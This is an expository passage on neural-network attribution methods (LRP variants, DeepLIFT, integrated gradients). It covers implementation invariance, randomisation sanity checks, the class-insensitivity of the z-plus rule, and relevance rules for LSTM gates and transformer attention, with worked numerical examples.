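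How a method is described also depends on where the expansion starts. Deng and colleagues expanded around the input instead of the reference, and classified leave-one-out as ignoring interactions. The later paper finds that leave-one-out counts each interaction in full for every input involved. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), the expansion around zero has a single term, the joint effect of 6, and leave-one-out gives all of it to each input. In the expansion around (2, 3), removing one input leaves the other unchanged, so the joint term vanishes and the first-order term alone gives the score. Both calculations give each input a score of 6.

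## Whether scores may depend on how a function is implemented

An attribution method can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output on every input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call such networks functionally equivalent. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, they argue that a method should always give identical scores for functionally equivalent networks, an axiom they call implementation invariance.

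*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) argues that an attribution assigns credit or blame for the output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't mention the layers in between. A network can also have more parameters than its function needs, so training may reach different parameter values for the same function, depending on where it started. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that scores may carry information about the architecture if the method breaks implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function should get the same scores.

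Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted experiments. A low test result could come from the unnatural inputs the test creates, a fault in the model or a fault in the attribution method. They could not think of a test that could distinguish these causes.

### Two networks that compute the same function

The gradient satisfies the axiom because a derivative depends only on the function. The chain rule calculates it through the hidden layers, but any other layers that compute the same function give the same derivative.

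LRP and DeepLIFT replace derivatives with ratios of finite differences, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule doesn't hold for these in general. The formula they give as an illustration doesn't show this. It has a single quantity g that determines h, which in turn determines f, and it claims that

Δf/Δg ≠ (Δf/Δh) · (Δh/Δg)

But Δh cancels, so the two sides are equal whenever Δh isn't zero. The problem only arises when a neuron has several inputs. The ratio for that neuron then depends on the combined change in its inputs, and the Rescale rule applies that ratio to each input. DeepLIFT's multipliers still obey their own chain rule, which guarantees that the scores add up to the right total, but an input's share of that total can depend on which other inputs feed the same neuron.

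Their example shows this correctly. It consists of two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks have the same architecture and differ only in the position of the bias of −1. If x1 is at least 1, the argument of the outer ReLU is x1 − 1 − ReLU(x2) in both networks. If x1 is below 1, that argument is zero or negative in both, so both outputs are 0. The networks are therefore functionally equivalent.

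At (3, 1) both outputs are 1, and at the reference (0, 0) both are 0. In f, the sum in the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. This halves the contributions of both inputs, and the Rescale scores are

x1: 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

x2: −1 × 1/2 = −0.5

In g, the sum in the ReLU that receives x1 rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The sum in the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The scores are

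x1: 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2

x2: −1 × 1 = −1

The bias raises a ReLU's threshold by one unit. In f, both inputs feed that ReLU, so both contributions shrink. In g, only x1 feeds it, so x2's contribution stays at −1.

Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), both outputs stay at 0 for the first half and have the gradient (1, −1) for the second half.

### Why the treatment of biases decides the result for LRP

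*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the same scores for LRP and DeepLIFT: (1.5, −0.5) on f and (2, −1) on g. These figures hold for only one version of LRP.

Under LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator, the outer ReLU in f has a sum of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and a relevance of 1, so x1 receives 3, and x2 and the bias each receive −1. In g, the outer sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the neuron fed by x1 receives 2 and x2 receives −1. The sum in that neuron is 3 − 1 = 2, so it sends (3/2) × 2 = 3 to x1 and −1 to its bias. The input scores are (3, −1) for both networks.

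We get the published figures if we leave the bias out of the denominator. The outer neuron in f then divides its relevance of 1 in the ratio 3 : −1, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the neuron fed by x1 has no other input, so it passes its whole relevance of 2 to x1. Sundararajan and colleagues cite the version of LRP in Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, which sums only the inputs' contributions in the denominator.

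LRP-0 satisfies the axiom for any two functionally equivalent ReLU networks, not just this pair, except at inputs where the gradient is undefined. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-0 equals gradient×input in ReLU networks if ε is negligible, and gradient×input depends only on the function and the input. The total relevance of the biases must also be the same, because it is the output minus the sum of the input scores, but its division among the individual biases can change. If we redistribute the biases' relevance to the inputs, the input scores can again depend on where each bias is, because a bias in a shared neuron affects the scores of all that neuron's inputs.

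The table compares the scores at (3, 1). For the alpha-beta rule, a neuron with only one contribution passes on its relevance unchanged.

| Method | Scores on f | Scores on g |
|---|---|---|
| gradient×input and LRP-0 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP-0, bias left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0, bias shared equally | (2.5, −1.5) | (2, −1) |
| alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | (2, −0.5) | (4, −1) |
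| gamma rule, γ = 1 | (1.5, −0.25) | (1.6, −0.33) |
| z-plus rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| integrated gradients and Shapley values | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

A method breaks the axiom if its scores differ on any pair of equivalent networks, so matching scores on this pair don't show that a method satisfies it. RevealCancel's scores match here but differ on a simpler pair. For ReLU(x1 − x2) at (5, 3) with a zero reference, it gives x1 a score of 3.5 and x2 a score of −1.5. If a separate linear neuron first computes x1 − x2, the ReLU receives a single positive difference of 2, and the scores become 5 and −3. The z-plus rule's scores also match here, but they depend on how one handles batch normalisation, as shown below.

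The LRP result also matters for the paper's other axiom, sensitivity. This axiom requires that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. In ReLU networks, LRP-0 satisfies invariance but fails sensitivity, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP and DeepLIFT with addressing sensitivity and fault them on invariance. They show that the gradient fails sensitivity using a one-input version of the saturated network from the DeepLIFT section. LRP-0 fails on the same network because all the relevance goes to the constant.

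### The order of multiplication

LRP needs a further rule for a product of two activations. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, gives each factor half of the product's relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule also breaks implementation invariance, using the example of the function x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24.

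If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the last multiplication gives 12 to x3 and 12 to the product x1·x2, which then gives 6 to each of its factors, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes x1·(x2·x3), the scores are (12, 6, 6). In both cases, the factor multiplied last gets twice as much as either of the others. With a zero reference, DeepLIFT's averaging rule for products gives the same scores, since it also splits each product equally.

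Leave-one-out gives 24 to every input in both cases, because setting any factor to zero removes the whole output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero reference give 8 to each. A rule that treated the multiplication of all three factors as one operation and split the relevance equally among them would also give 8 to each.

You et al. then tested the rule on a small attention network. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. It computes three matrices from the input, the queries Q, keys K and values V, and multiplies them. Ordinary attention applies a softmax between the two multiplications, which fixes their order. Linear attention omits the softmax, so (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal.

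They built one network for each order, with the same weights, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. The networks processed each 14 × 14 image as a sequence of 196 pixels and reached 85 per cent accuracy. For each method, they measured the Pearson correlation between the two networks' scores, and between each network's scores and those from leave-one-out. A value of 1 means the two lists match up to a shift and a positive scaling, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

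| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out, one network | With leave-one-out, the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The effect also occurs in a trained network, where changing the order of multiplication altered the scores noticeably but left them correlated with the originals at 0.79. This result doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary transformers, where the softmax rules out this particular rewriting. You and colleagues suggest only that standard attention may break the axiom as well.

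The comparison with leave-one-out is harder to interpret. You and colleagues conclude from the result for integrated gradients that invariance is necessary but not sufficient for faithful scores. But leave-one-out can itself mislead when features interact, and it gave both inputs of the example network a score of 0. They also divided each list of scores by its sum before calculating the correlations. If that sum is negative, the division reverses the sign of every score in the list and therefore the sign of the correlation.

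Implementation invariance isn't enough to make scores informative. A method that divided the change in the output equally among all inputs would satisfy the axiom, since it uses only the function's values, but its scores wouldn't show which inputs mattered. Invariant methods can also give different scores for the same function, as integrated gradients and Shapley values did on the example network.

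### Explaining the function or the computation

Whether violating implementation invariance is a fault depends on what an attribution should explain. Someone who wants to know why a bank's model rejected a loan application is asking about the function the model computes. If the bank replaced the model with another that computes the same function, every application, original or revised, would get the same decision as before, so it would be odd for the stated reasons to change.

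Someone who asks how a network reaches its output is asking about its computation, which can differ between networks that give the same outputs. The network g applies a threshold to x1 before subtracting x2, while f applies the threshold to the difference between them. The Rescale scores reflect this. For g, (2, −1) means that x1 exceeded its threshold by 2 and x2 took away 1. For f, (1.5, −0.5) means that the difference between x1 and x2 rose by 2 and half of that rise went into reaching the threshold. The two networks give the same output for every input, but changing a hidden neuron can make their outputs differ. If we set the neuron fed by x1 to 1, f outputs 0 for every x2, while g outputs 1 when x2 is 0.

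Some uses of LRP and DeepLIFT require this second view. A hidden neuron's relevance has no meaning apart from the network that implements the function. You et al. mention research that treats products of activations as the backbone of "attention circuits" and tries to reverse-engineer what a model computes. A method would fail at that task if it explained different circuits identically.

This is a good defence of scores for hidden neurons but a weaker one for scores on the inputs. One number per input doesn't show where the threshold is, so a user who sees (2, −1) can't work out the mechanism that produced it. The defence also requires the difference in scores to reflect a difference in mechanism that somebody might care about. The position of a threshold may be such a difference, but the order of multiplication in linear attention hardly is, since a programmer may choose it just to make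 the calculation faster.

The epsilon rule has a similar problem with the scale of a hidden neuron. In the example network, we can multiply the weights and bias of h1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10 without changing the function the network computes. But with ε = 1 in the hidden layer, the scores change from (1.67, 0.83) to (2.81, 0.55), because the stabiliser is now small compared with the sum in h1.

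LRP-0 shares the gradient's invariance but also its noise. The gamma and z-plus rules reduce that noise, but their scores depend on how the network groups its contributions into neurons. A user may reasonably accept this dependence to get a more stable heatmap, but small differences between two models' heatmaps are then not good evidence that the models respond to different things.

### Merged batch normalisation and other rewritings

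Most users of LRP meet this problem with batch normalisation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) points out that one can replace a batch normalisation layer with a 1×1 convolution, which acts on each image position separately, or merge it with a neighbouring layer. Both options leave the network's output unchanged, but they can distribute relevance differently under rules such as z-plus.

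In the earlier example of a neuron with contributions of 4 and −6, merging changed the z-plus scores. LRP-0 gives 4 and −6 to the two inputs with or without merging. Merging doesn't affect Rescale either, because its multipliers for linear steps are the weights, and multiplying the weights of two successive layers gives the weights of the merged layer. Merging therefore affects the gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus rules, and the epsilon rule when ε is large.

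The usual practice is to merge each normalisation layer with the closest convolutional or fully connected layer, as *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) does this before applying a version of the gamma rule. Pahde and colleagues call the procedure canonization and describe the result as the canonical form of all models that implement the function. This description is too broad. Merging gives the same scores to networks that differ only in their normalisation layers, but f and g have no such layers, so merging does not change them and their Rescale scores still differ.

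Merging is still a sensible convention because it removes a difference that doesn't affect the prediction. Anyone comparing heatmaps from two models should merge the layers in both and report this along with the propagation rules. Deployment software often merges normalisation layers for speed, so a z-plus heatmap of the deployed model may differ from one made during development, even though every prediction is the same.

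You and colleagues suggest extending the idea to transformers by treating larger attention blocks as single units, but they haven't developed or tested such a rule. Until one exists, users can check whether their own results depend on the implementation by rewriting part of a network in an equivalent form and recomputing the scores. If the ranking of the top features changes, it depends on how the network is written, and a user who wants to explain the function shouldn't rely on it.

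## Whether scores depend on the class and on the later layers

Implementation invariance requires equal scores when two networks compute the same function. A less controversial requirement is that explanations should usually change when the network computes a different function. Several LRP rules produce scores that are almost independent of the last layers. Those layers determine how much each feature counts towards each class, so scores that don't depend on them can't explain why the network scored one class above another.

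### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace a network's trained weights with random ones, recompute the heatmap and compare it with the original. A heatmap that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned. In the cascading version, they start with the top layer and work downwards until the whole network is random. In the independent version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the rest as trained.

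They measured similarity in several ways, including rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. The gradient passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which is the gradient with negative values set to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same as layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug had kept these heatmaps identical for the early layers, but they also found no change after randomising the last layer.

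For gradient×input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the scores' signs. In the scores for a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the scores even when they have lost their meaning. The same is true of LRP-0 in ReLU networks.

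### How Sixt and colleagues tested LRP and DeepLIFT

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to DeepLIFT, several LRP rules and other methods that change the backward pass. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. All results came from 200 validation images.

They first kept the trained networks unchanged and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The heatmaps for the two classes had an SSIM very close to 1 for most of the modified methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, they used the z-plus rule throughout VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph, and the two heatmaps looked the same.

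The randomisation test divided the methods into the same groups. For one group, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after randomisation reached the convolutional layers. With z-plus, a random last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole heatmap, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original with the inverted heatmap and kept the higher similarity.

Their own measure, cosine similarity convergence, tests the backward rule without randomising the network. They replace the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, propagate both downwards and compute the cosine similarity at every layer below:

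s(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖·‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In convolutional layers, it is computed separately at each position. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths in total.

Every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99, although the alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Convergence didn't require a deep network, since the median similarity for z-plus was above 0.999999 on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. Sixt and colleagues count LRP-0 as a gradient method, so in their abstract they name DeepLIFT as the only exception among the modified rules.

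### Why z-plus forgets the class

Each step of the z-plus rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix. The entry in row i and column k is the share of neuron k's relevance that goes to input i. No entry is negative, and each column sums to 1 if the biases receive nothing. Propagating relevance from the top of the network to the input multiplies these matrices together. Suppose that every layer has the matrix

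[[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

and that one class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and another with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Class starting at (1, 0) | Class starting at (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

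Each layer shrinks the difference between the two classes to a fifth of its previous size. The total stays at 1 throughout, so checking for conservation can't reveal the problem.

After many layers, every column of the product is nearly a multiple of a single vector c. Such a matrix has rank 1 and can be written as C = c·γᵀ, where γ is another vector. For any starting relevance v,

C·v = c·(γᵀv)

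The bracket is a single number, so v affects only the size and sign of the result. Scaling the heatmap for display removes the size, leaving only the sign dependent on v. The vector c still depends on the image and the lower layers, so the heatmap can outline an object convincingly while containing almost no information about the class.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to rank 1 if the sequence of matrices has a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when their neurons share no input. In the proof, multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the product's columns with non-negative combinations of the old ones. The new columns lie within the cone spanned by the old ones, so the largest angle between columns can't increase, and the conditions on the limit make it shrink to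 zero.

The theorem concerns an infinite product, so it doesn't determine how fast the product converges in a real network. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutions can slow convergence. A 1×1 convolution doesn't mix positions, so the relevance converges separately at each position. Larger kernels overlap and spread the convergence across the image, though more slowly than a fully connected layer.

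### Why LRP-0 and DeepLIFT escape

LRP-0 allows negative shares. If a neuron's inputs contribute 3 and −1, they receive 1.5 and −0.5 times its relevance. With the matrix [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]] in every layer, three layers turn (1, 0) into (4.5, −3.5) and (0, 1) into (−3.5, 4.5). Both still sum to 1, but the difference between the classes doubles at each layer. This growth keeps the two classes' scores distinct but also amplifies noise.

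DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies each signed weight by a ReLU factor between 0 and 1, so its matrices also keep their negative entries. RevealCancel uses separate multipliers for positive and negative differences, but a negative weight carries contributions from one group to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, the two groups became independent chains of matrices and both converged, as expected from the theorem. (The product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries.) *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP heatmaps changed when the weights were randomized.

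The theorem doesn't apply to the alpha-beta rule when β is above 0, because some shares are negative, but the rule can still lose information from the later layers. If α = 2 and β = 1, and x1 raises both of two neurons while x2 lowers both, each neuron sends 2 times its relevance to x1 and −1 times its relevance to x2. The inputs' scores then depend only on the sum of the two neurons' relevances, so a single layer removes all information about how relevance was divided between them. If x1 instead raises the first neuron and lowers the second, while x2 does the opposite, the difference between the inputs' scores is three times the difference between the neurons' relevances.

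Real layers contain both cases, so experiments are needed to show which effect is stronger. In the experiments by Sixt and colleagues, the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 still converged, and α = 5 and β = 4 converged considerably on ResNet-50. Raising β further would weaken the convergence, but the heatmaps were already noisier at α = 5.

### The case against the randomisation test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that methods rank differently under the randomisation test than under tests of faithfulness. On three ImageNet classifiers, several LRP variants and guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient under randomisation, but much better when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how far the prediction fell.

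One reason is that the test rewards noise. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, a covariance of 0.8 gives 0.8, while a covariance of 0 gives 0. Two heatmaps of independent random noise therefore look like the output of a method that is highly sensitive to the model. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and squared error. The low similarity of LRP-0 heatmaps could thus come partly from the gradient's noise.

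They also argue that a faithful heatmap should sometimes change little under randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't either, whatever their weights, so the grass should score zero before and after. When they randomised the upper part of VGG-16, many contours were still marked as relevant, and grass and the surface of a lake as irrelevant.

Skip connections are another reason a heatmap may change little when a layer is randomised. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34. The logits before and after were strongly correlated because the skip connection still carried the old signal, and the LRP heatmap barely changed. When they separated the relevance passing through the randomised layer from that passing through the skip connection, they found that the layer's share had changed a lot but was only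 a small part of the total.

Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron has two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other. With random weights drawn from a normal distribution around zero, and given that the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

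1/2 − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03

This result covers one neuron, but it helps explain why bright, detailed regions keep high scores under a random classifier.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a heatmap responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) gives a further reason for caution, because guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on tasks designed so that different models had to recognise different objects in the same images.

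This argument is convincing against treating low similarity as a mark of quality, but it is a weaker defense of z-plus. Noise lowers similarity, so it can't explain values near 1. The comparison of two classes and the cosine measure both leave the trained network intact, so the objection that random models are implausible doesn't apply to them. Binder and colleagues' VGG-16 heatmaps come from a composite of LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the gamma rule in the layers below, so they don't show that z-plus works when used throughout the network.

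Researchers still use the test in the way Binder and colleagues warn against. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised an image transformer, found little similarity between the old and new heatmaps, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low similarity is consistent with that conclusion, but heatmaps of random noise would also have differed from each other.

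### When two classes should have similar heatmaps

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) argue in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that heatmaps for different classes can be similar without the explanation method being at fault. An image classifier uses the same layers to extract features for every class, and only the last layer weights them differently. If the features for "cat" and "dog" are in the same parts of the picture, the two heatmaps should look alike.

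That can happen, but z-plus can also give identical scores when two classes depend on different inputs. Consider a network with three hidden neurons and two logits:

u = ReLU(x1 + x2), v1 = ReLU(x1), v2 = ReLU(x2)

A = u − v2, B = u − v1

For non-negative inputs, A equals x1 and B equals x2. At (1, 1), both logits are 1. The z-plus rule discards the negative contributions that distinguish the two classes, so the subtracted neurons receive no relevance. All the relevance goes to u, which splits it equally between x1 and x2, giving scores of (0.5, 0.5) for both classes. LRP-0, and Rescale with a zero reference, correctly give (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B.

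A composite of rules can recover this evidence. With LRP-0 in the output layer and z-plus below it, u receives a relevance of 2 for class A and v2 receives −1. Each input then receives 1 from u, and x2 also receives −1 from v2, so the scores are again (1, 0).

In larger networks, the recovery is partial. Sixt and colleagues found that composite heatmaps for VGG-16 changed when they randomised the top layers, but the relevance began to converge as soon as it reached the convolutional layers. The top layers could make whole regions stronger or weaker without changing which details stood out within them. Sixt and Landgraf describe this as scaling a fixed heatmap on a coarse grid. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the choice of class can change the strength of 64 regions. On ResNet-50, the last layers have 7 × 7 positions, and a few 3 × 3 convolutions mix nearly all of them,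 so the composite still converged across the whole image.

Another remedy is to contrast the chosen class with the others. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* computes one heatmap for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together, divides each by its sum, subtracts the second from the first and sets negative results to zero. This leaves only the relevance that the chosen class has in excess of the others.

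Subtraction can only amplify a difference that remains. In the three-layer matrix example, it leaves (0.008, −0.008), which correctly favours the first input but is under 1 per cent of the relevance and would shrink fivefold with each further layer. In the network with logits A and B, the two z-plus heatmaps are identical, so their difference is zero everywhere. A related method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, performs the subtraction at the last fully connected layer, before propagating the relevance to earlier layers. Sixt and colleagues accept that this makes heatmaps more sensitive to the class, but expect that sensitivity to disappear again in a network with more fully connected layers.

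### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues also questioned how much the convergence matters in practice. They tested heatmaps on a network that answers questions about rendered scenes, where the relevant objects are known. Using z-plus in every hidden layer and the z-B rule at the input worked best. Adding LRP-0-like rules near the output gave equal or slightly worse results. They couldn't confirm that convergence harmed the heatmaps in their 12-layer network, and suggested that it might become dominant only in networks with very many layers. The near-perfect convergence in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network counts against that suggestion.

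Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93.47 per cent accuracy (the original reached 93.3 per cent) and compared 1,000 z-plus heatmaps. Explaining a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", did not visibly change the heatmap, but asking a different question about the same picture highlighted different objects.

Both results can hold because the network pairs up positions in the image and attaches an encoding of the question to every pair. Positions that match the question then produce stronger activations in the forward pass. Since z-plus divides relevance according to activations, it can highlight the right object without using any information about the answer. A rule that ignores the last layers can therefore score well on CLEVR-XAI.

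The re-run is weaker evidence about the last layers than Sixt and Landgraf suggest. The network has to use the same part of the image to decide whether an object is a cube or a sphere, so heatmaps for both answers should highlight that object. But edges that support "cube" ought to count against "sphere", and z-plus can't show this. Its heatmaps can show which parts of the image the network used, but not why it gave its answer. Sixt and Landgraf also warn that the explanation would not reveal it if somebody retrained the last layers to call cubes spheres.

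### Which rules the objection still reaches

The objection applies most clearly when the z-plus rule is used in every layer, as it is in most deep Taylor heatmaps and in excitation backpropagation. It applies almost as clearly to the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 in every layer, although the evidence for that case is experimental. Neither approach is a sound basis for claims about why a deep classifier chose one class over another.

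How well composites reflect the class depends on the network. On VGG-16-like networks, they can show which region supports a class, but their fine detail may carry little information about the class. On ResNet-50, the composites that Sixt and colleagues tested don't show even the region. Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule. This rule approaches z-plus as γ grows, so small values of γ near the output should preserve more class information. This agrees with the finding by Pahde and colleagues that class sensitivity depended mostly on γ in the fully connected layers.

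LRP-0, DeepLIFT, and the epsilon rule with a tiny ε avoid the convergence. That removes one reason to distrust them, but a noisy heatmap can pass every test described here.

Some uses don't require class information. Sixt and colleagues cite brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features may be enough because the disease affects the whole brain and there is little conflicting evidence. They also suspect that the problem went unnoticed for so long because most pictures in standard image collections show one object. Explaining both logits for a picture that contains two known classes is a more demanding check, and it takes one extra backward pass. If the relevance doesn't move from one object to the other, the heatmap can't support a claim about either class in particular.

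## Rules for attention and other transformer layers

The rules described so far divide a neuron's relevance among activations that the network multiplies by constant weights. LSTMs and transformers also multiply activations by each other, so both factors depend on the input. For example, activations of 0.5 and 4 have a product of 2, which might have a relevance of 2. If we treat one activation as a constant weight, the proportional rule gives the other all the relevance. Applying the rule to both would give each a relevance of 2, for a total of 4, so products of activations need a separate rule.

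### Gates in LSTMs

At each step of a sequence, an LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate and adds the result to a running memory:

p = tanh(s) · sigmoid(g)

Here s and g are weighted sums. Arras and colleagues give the signal all of p's relevance and the gate none, and the relevance then continues through s as usual. One reason is that gates are meant to control the flow of information without being information themselves.

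The other reason comes from deep Taylor decomposition. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only where s is zero. The nearest root therefore changes only s and leaves g as it is, so the gate's term in the expansion is zero. The expansion is exact if the signal passes through a ReLU or no nonlinearity at all. With tanh, it's only approximate. At s = 2, for example, the expansion uses a signal of 2 instead of the actual 0.96.

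Arras and colleagues compared this rule with three others, which split the relevance equally, in proportion to s and g, or in proportion to their absolute values. They tested the rules on an LSTM that rates the sentiment of film reviews, deleting up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. In correctly classified sentences, deleting the words that scored highest under the signal-only rule reduced accuracy about as fast as deleting those with the highest leave-one-out scores. Choosing words with the other three rules was almost equivalent to deleting words at random.

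Part of the poor performance may come from dividing by numbers at or near zero, so these failures don't necessarily mean that gates should get no relevance. The half-and-half rule can assign relevance to g even when g is zero, because the gate is then half open, and the next step down divides by g. The proportional split divides by s + g, which can also be close to zero. With s = 3 and g = −2.9, the signal gets 30 times the relevance of the product and the gate gets −29 times.

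An LSTM also multiplies its old memory by a forget gate at each step. If that gate is always 0.9, the relevance of an input from 20 steps earlier shrinks to 12 per cent of what it would be without the gate. This matches the forward pass, where the memory retains only 12 per cent of that input's contribution.

### What attention computes

A transformer represents each token (a piece of a word, or a patch of an image) as a list of numbers. Attention calculates a query, a key and a value for every token, each by weighted sums. It compares the queries with the keys, turns the resulting scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

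Z = QKᵀ/√d

A = softmax(Z)

O = AV

The number d is the length of each key. For one position with scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the softmax gives

Aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Attention thus contains two products of activations, QKᵀ and AV. The softmax between them isn't covered by the rule for a ReLU either, since each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs.

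For a small example, let one position have the query 1 and read from two tokens with keys ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0. With d = 1, the scores are 1.10 and 0, and the softmax turns them into weights of 3/4 and 1/4. If the tokens' values are 4 and 8, the output is

o = 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 8 = 5

and we suppose that its relevance is also 5.

### Sending relevance only through the values

*XAI for Transformers*, the 2022 paper by Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants. This is the LSTM rule again, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal. The method is known as CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. If position j reads from token i, and p numbers the entries of the value, the rule is

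R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (Aⱼᵢ·Vᵢₚ / Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

In the example, the two values get relevance of 3 and 2. The total relevance is conserved, but the queries and keys get none, so the relevance scores can't show why the attention weight at this position was larger for the first token.

### Splitting the product and linearising the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide each product equally between its two factors:

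R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (Aⱼᵢ·Vᵢₚ / 2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ (Aⱼᵢ·Vᵢₚ / 2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

Both formulas leave out the small stabiliser. Equal shares are also the Shapley values of a product with a zero reference, because the product is zero if either factor is missing. With three factors, the result can still depend on the order in which a network multiplies them (see the section on implementation invariance).

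The attention weights' relevance then has to pass through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues replace the softmax with its tangent at the actual scores and apply the proportional rule to that. The result is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σⱼ R(Aⱼ))

In the example, the weights have relevances of 1.5 and 1, for a total of 2.5. The first score gets a relevance of 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, and the second gets 0 because the score is 0. The first score's relevance is negative because the first token's value, 4, is below the current weighted average of 5, so giving that token more attention lowers the output. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so the −0.41 is again split in half, between the query and the key.

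| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| first value | 3 | 1.5 |
| second value | 2 | 1 |
| first key | 0 | −0.21 |
| second key | 0 | 0 |
| query | 0 | −0.21 |
| constant in the softmax | 0 | 2.91 |
| total (before rounding) | 5 | 5 |

The last entry for AttnLRP is the constant term of the tangent. The softmax received a relevance of 2.5 and passed −0.41 to the scores, so the constant holds 2.91, more than the softmax received. The values, keys and query together keep only 2.09 of the original 5. According to You and colleagues, these rules conserve relevance locally, but for the softmax this is true only if we count the constant as a neuron, as LRP does with biases.

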